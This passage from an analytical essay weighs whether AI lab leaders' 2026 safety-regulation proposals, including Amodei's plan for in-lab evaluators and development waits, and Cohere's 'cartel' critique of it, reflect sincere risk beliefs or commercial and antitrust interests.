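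The letter can't show how common the worry is, because the signatories were self-selected and their number gives no information about the people who declined to sign. If nearly all the signatories worked at two companies, the letter would be poor evidence about the other two.

OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Their employees therefore needed little courage to sign. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen staff would be much better evidence, especially one conducted before the Hugging Face incident.

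### Amodei's essay and the antitrust request

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each leading lab with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors do in large banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits. For instance, a model that could break into computers at a certain rate would have to pass specified tests before development continued. The third step was coordination with other governments, including undemocratic ones.

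Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The agreement between companies drew suspicion, and Amodei suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" for it.

American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. Courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. They weigh benefits against harms only when a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project. Holland & Knight explains that a promise to slow development together could count as a bare agreement to limit output, whereas a court would view joint safety research very differently if each company set its own timetable.

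The prohibition exists because such agreements can be very profitable. Suppose four labs each spend an extra $10 billion a year on training just to keep up with one another. If they all agreed to stop, each would save the money and keep its customers, who would get weaker models than competition would have given them. The labs would gain even if the agreement had no effect on smaller rivals. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

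Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a restriction Anthropic places on itself becomes a competitive advantage once the state extends it to competitors. But extending the restriction removes a disadvantage that Anthropic had accepted, and gives Anthropic an advantage only if compliance costs its competitors more.

Several facts support a more sincere reading of the antitrust request. The legal obstacle is real, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had argued for more room for safety cooperation ten months earlier. Amodei also called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to slow development (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*), and such a law would not need a private agreement. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of his plan within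 hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). All of them had long worried about AI, but they also ran the companies that would have belonged to the cartel.

Amodei's November essay, the sequel, concentrates on legislation. He asks for:

- risk assessments before a developer trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release;
- tests and audits by the government or approved outsiders, with a power to stop training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable;
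- evaluators inside the labs;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve the next generation;
- safety and security standards that rise with a model's abilities.

Under Amodei's proposal, federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas, and a company that complied could still be liable for negligence. The proposal is much stricter than the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October, and Amodei published it within weeks of the company's share offering. The offering has therefore not softened Anthropic's public demands so far.

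The waiting period could also hurt Anthropic. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, the company plans to use AI to build better AI and tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails. A mandatory wait would slow that plan along with everyone else's. For now Anthropic is testing a voluntary wait of only 14 days. A company would do that whether it feared falling behind or mainly wanted to restrain its competitors.

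### Cohere

Cohere, a Canadian lab that installs models on its customers' own machines, published an essay the day after Amodei's September proposal. In it, chief executive Aidan Gomez called the leading labs' plan "a cartel by any other name". He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few dominant companies writing them.

He offered two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three credit rating agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Bond issuers paid for their ratings, and the agencies later gave top marks to mortgage securities that failed. In 1985 European carmakers argued that their products were too complex and dangerous for just anyone to service, and sought an exemption from competition law that let them control who was qualified.

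The comparison with rating agencies is a good one, whatever Gomez's motives, because Anthropic's draft bill would also have let developers choose and pay their evaluators.

His beliefs and his business both predict this position. In 2023 he told the Guardian that focusing on doomsday scenarios distracted politicians from more immediate harms, such as misinformation. He now writes that he does not "downplay the risks", and the dangers he describes are mostly cyberattacks and failures in banks or defence systems. Someone with these views would see little reason to let competitors coordinate a slowdown, and if he also sold private installations, he would fear standards written by companies that can monitor and switch off their own models.

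If the largest labs slowed down and left everyone else alone, Cohere would have time to catch up, so it might have welcomed their plan for commercial reasons. This slightly weakens the commercial explanation, but Gomez could reasonably expect their standards to reach his company eventually, through a law or his customers' contracts.

Mandatory testing for large developers only, with a guarantee that it would never apply to smaller ones, would better separate commercial interest from risk beliefs as explanations for Cohere's stance. Cohere's commercial interest would favour the requirement, while doubt about catastrophe would count against it. Cohere's stance on the proposals so far doesn't support either explanation over the other.

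### Whether beliefs follow interests

A developer's business model may shape what its executives sincerely believe about risk. An executive who profits from closed models may come to believe that open weights are dangerous, while one who gives models away may come to believe that secrecy is the real threat. Their beliefs would then predict their policy positions very well, but only because the business model had shaped those beliefs.

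Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) found this kind of bias in an experiment in which people negotiated an injury case as either plaintiff or defendant. The two sides disagreed much more about what a judge would award if they learned their roles before reading the evidence rather than after.

Beliefs about AI risk are harder to dismiss as self-serving when they predate a commercial interest in AI. Amodei was working on AI's dangers years before Anthropic sold Claude. Fortune quotes him as saying that when the founders started Anthropic, "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money". Altman and Musk also voiced fears about AI before founding their AI companies.

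This reply leaves two difficulties. The first is that investors, customers and staff choose which companies to support, so the market may favour founders whose beliefs happen to be profitable. Beliefs and profits could then match without any founder changing their mind.

Early statements are also mostly about whether AI is dangerous, while bills are about what to do. Commercial interest has more room to influence judgements about what to do. A founder can still believe that AI might kill everyone but decide, as his company grows, that a particular audit is useless or that pausing alone would only help a competitor. Altman may be an example, since he was publicly worried in 2015 but later dropped his request for licensing. He might have had good reasons, but his early statements can't show whether he did.

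### Whether caution is a commercial asset

Anthropic's safety identity also helps it make money. The company warned in its share filing that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Amodei writes that responsible practices have attracted many recruits and sometimes customers. On this view, supporting rules is a way for the company to protect its investment in safety.

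A reputation for care can also make weak rules look respectable. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, argued that Amodei's opposition to the state moratorium could help bring about a weak federal standard. They compared it to Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and made audits optional, although campaigners had wanted a ban on police use.

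Mandatory rules may not protect a safety identity, because they can also make it less distinctive. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on careful testing and earns $150 million from customers who can't find equally well-tested models elsewhere, for a gain of $50 million. If a law then makes its competitors test as carefully and half of those customers leave, the company earns $75 million from the rest but still spends $100 million on testing, so it loses $25 million a year. It should oppose the law unless its competitors' new costs benefit it by more than the $75 million a year it lost when those customers left.

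Amodei's account of recruiting is some evidence that he is willing to lose this distinction. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic, so that those companies will copy it. A firm that treated caution purely as a selling point would want its competitors to stay careless. Fortune (2026) reports that in August he also told critics that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". Anthropic's June framework exempts small developers, which fits that claim.

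But a company may keep its reputation for being first long after others have caught up. It may also want rules because a competitor's disaster would hurt the whole industry. Nolan notes a warning in Anthropic's filing that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. That is a sound commercial reason to want everyone to be careful, but it also applies to OpenAI and Google, which have asked for less regulation than Anthropic has.

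Amodei's own theory makes it harder to separate his beliefs from his company's interests. He believes that a leading company can pull its competitors towards safer practices, and can pull harder if it is ahead. On that theory, almost anything that helps Anthropic win customers also makes AI safer, so his beliefs and his company's interests usually lead to the same action. Even a sincere person in his position could find it as hard as his critics do to tell which had motivated him.
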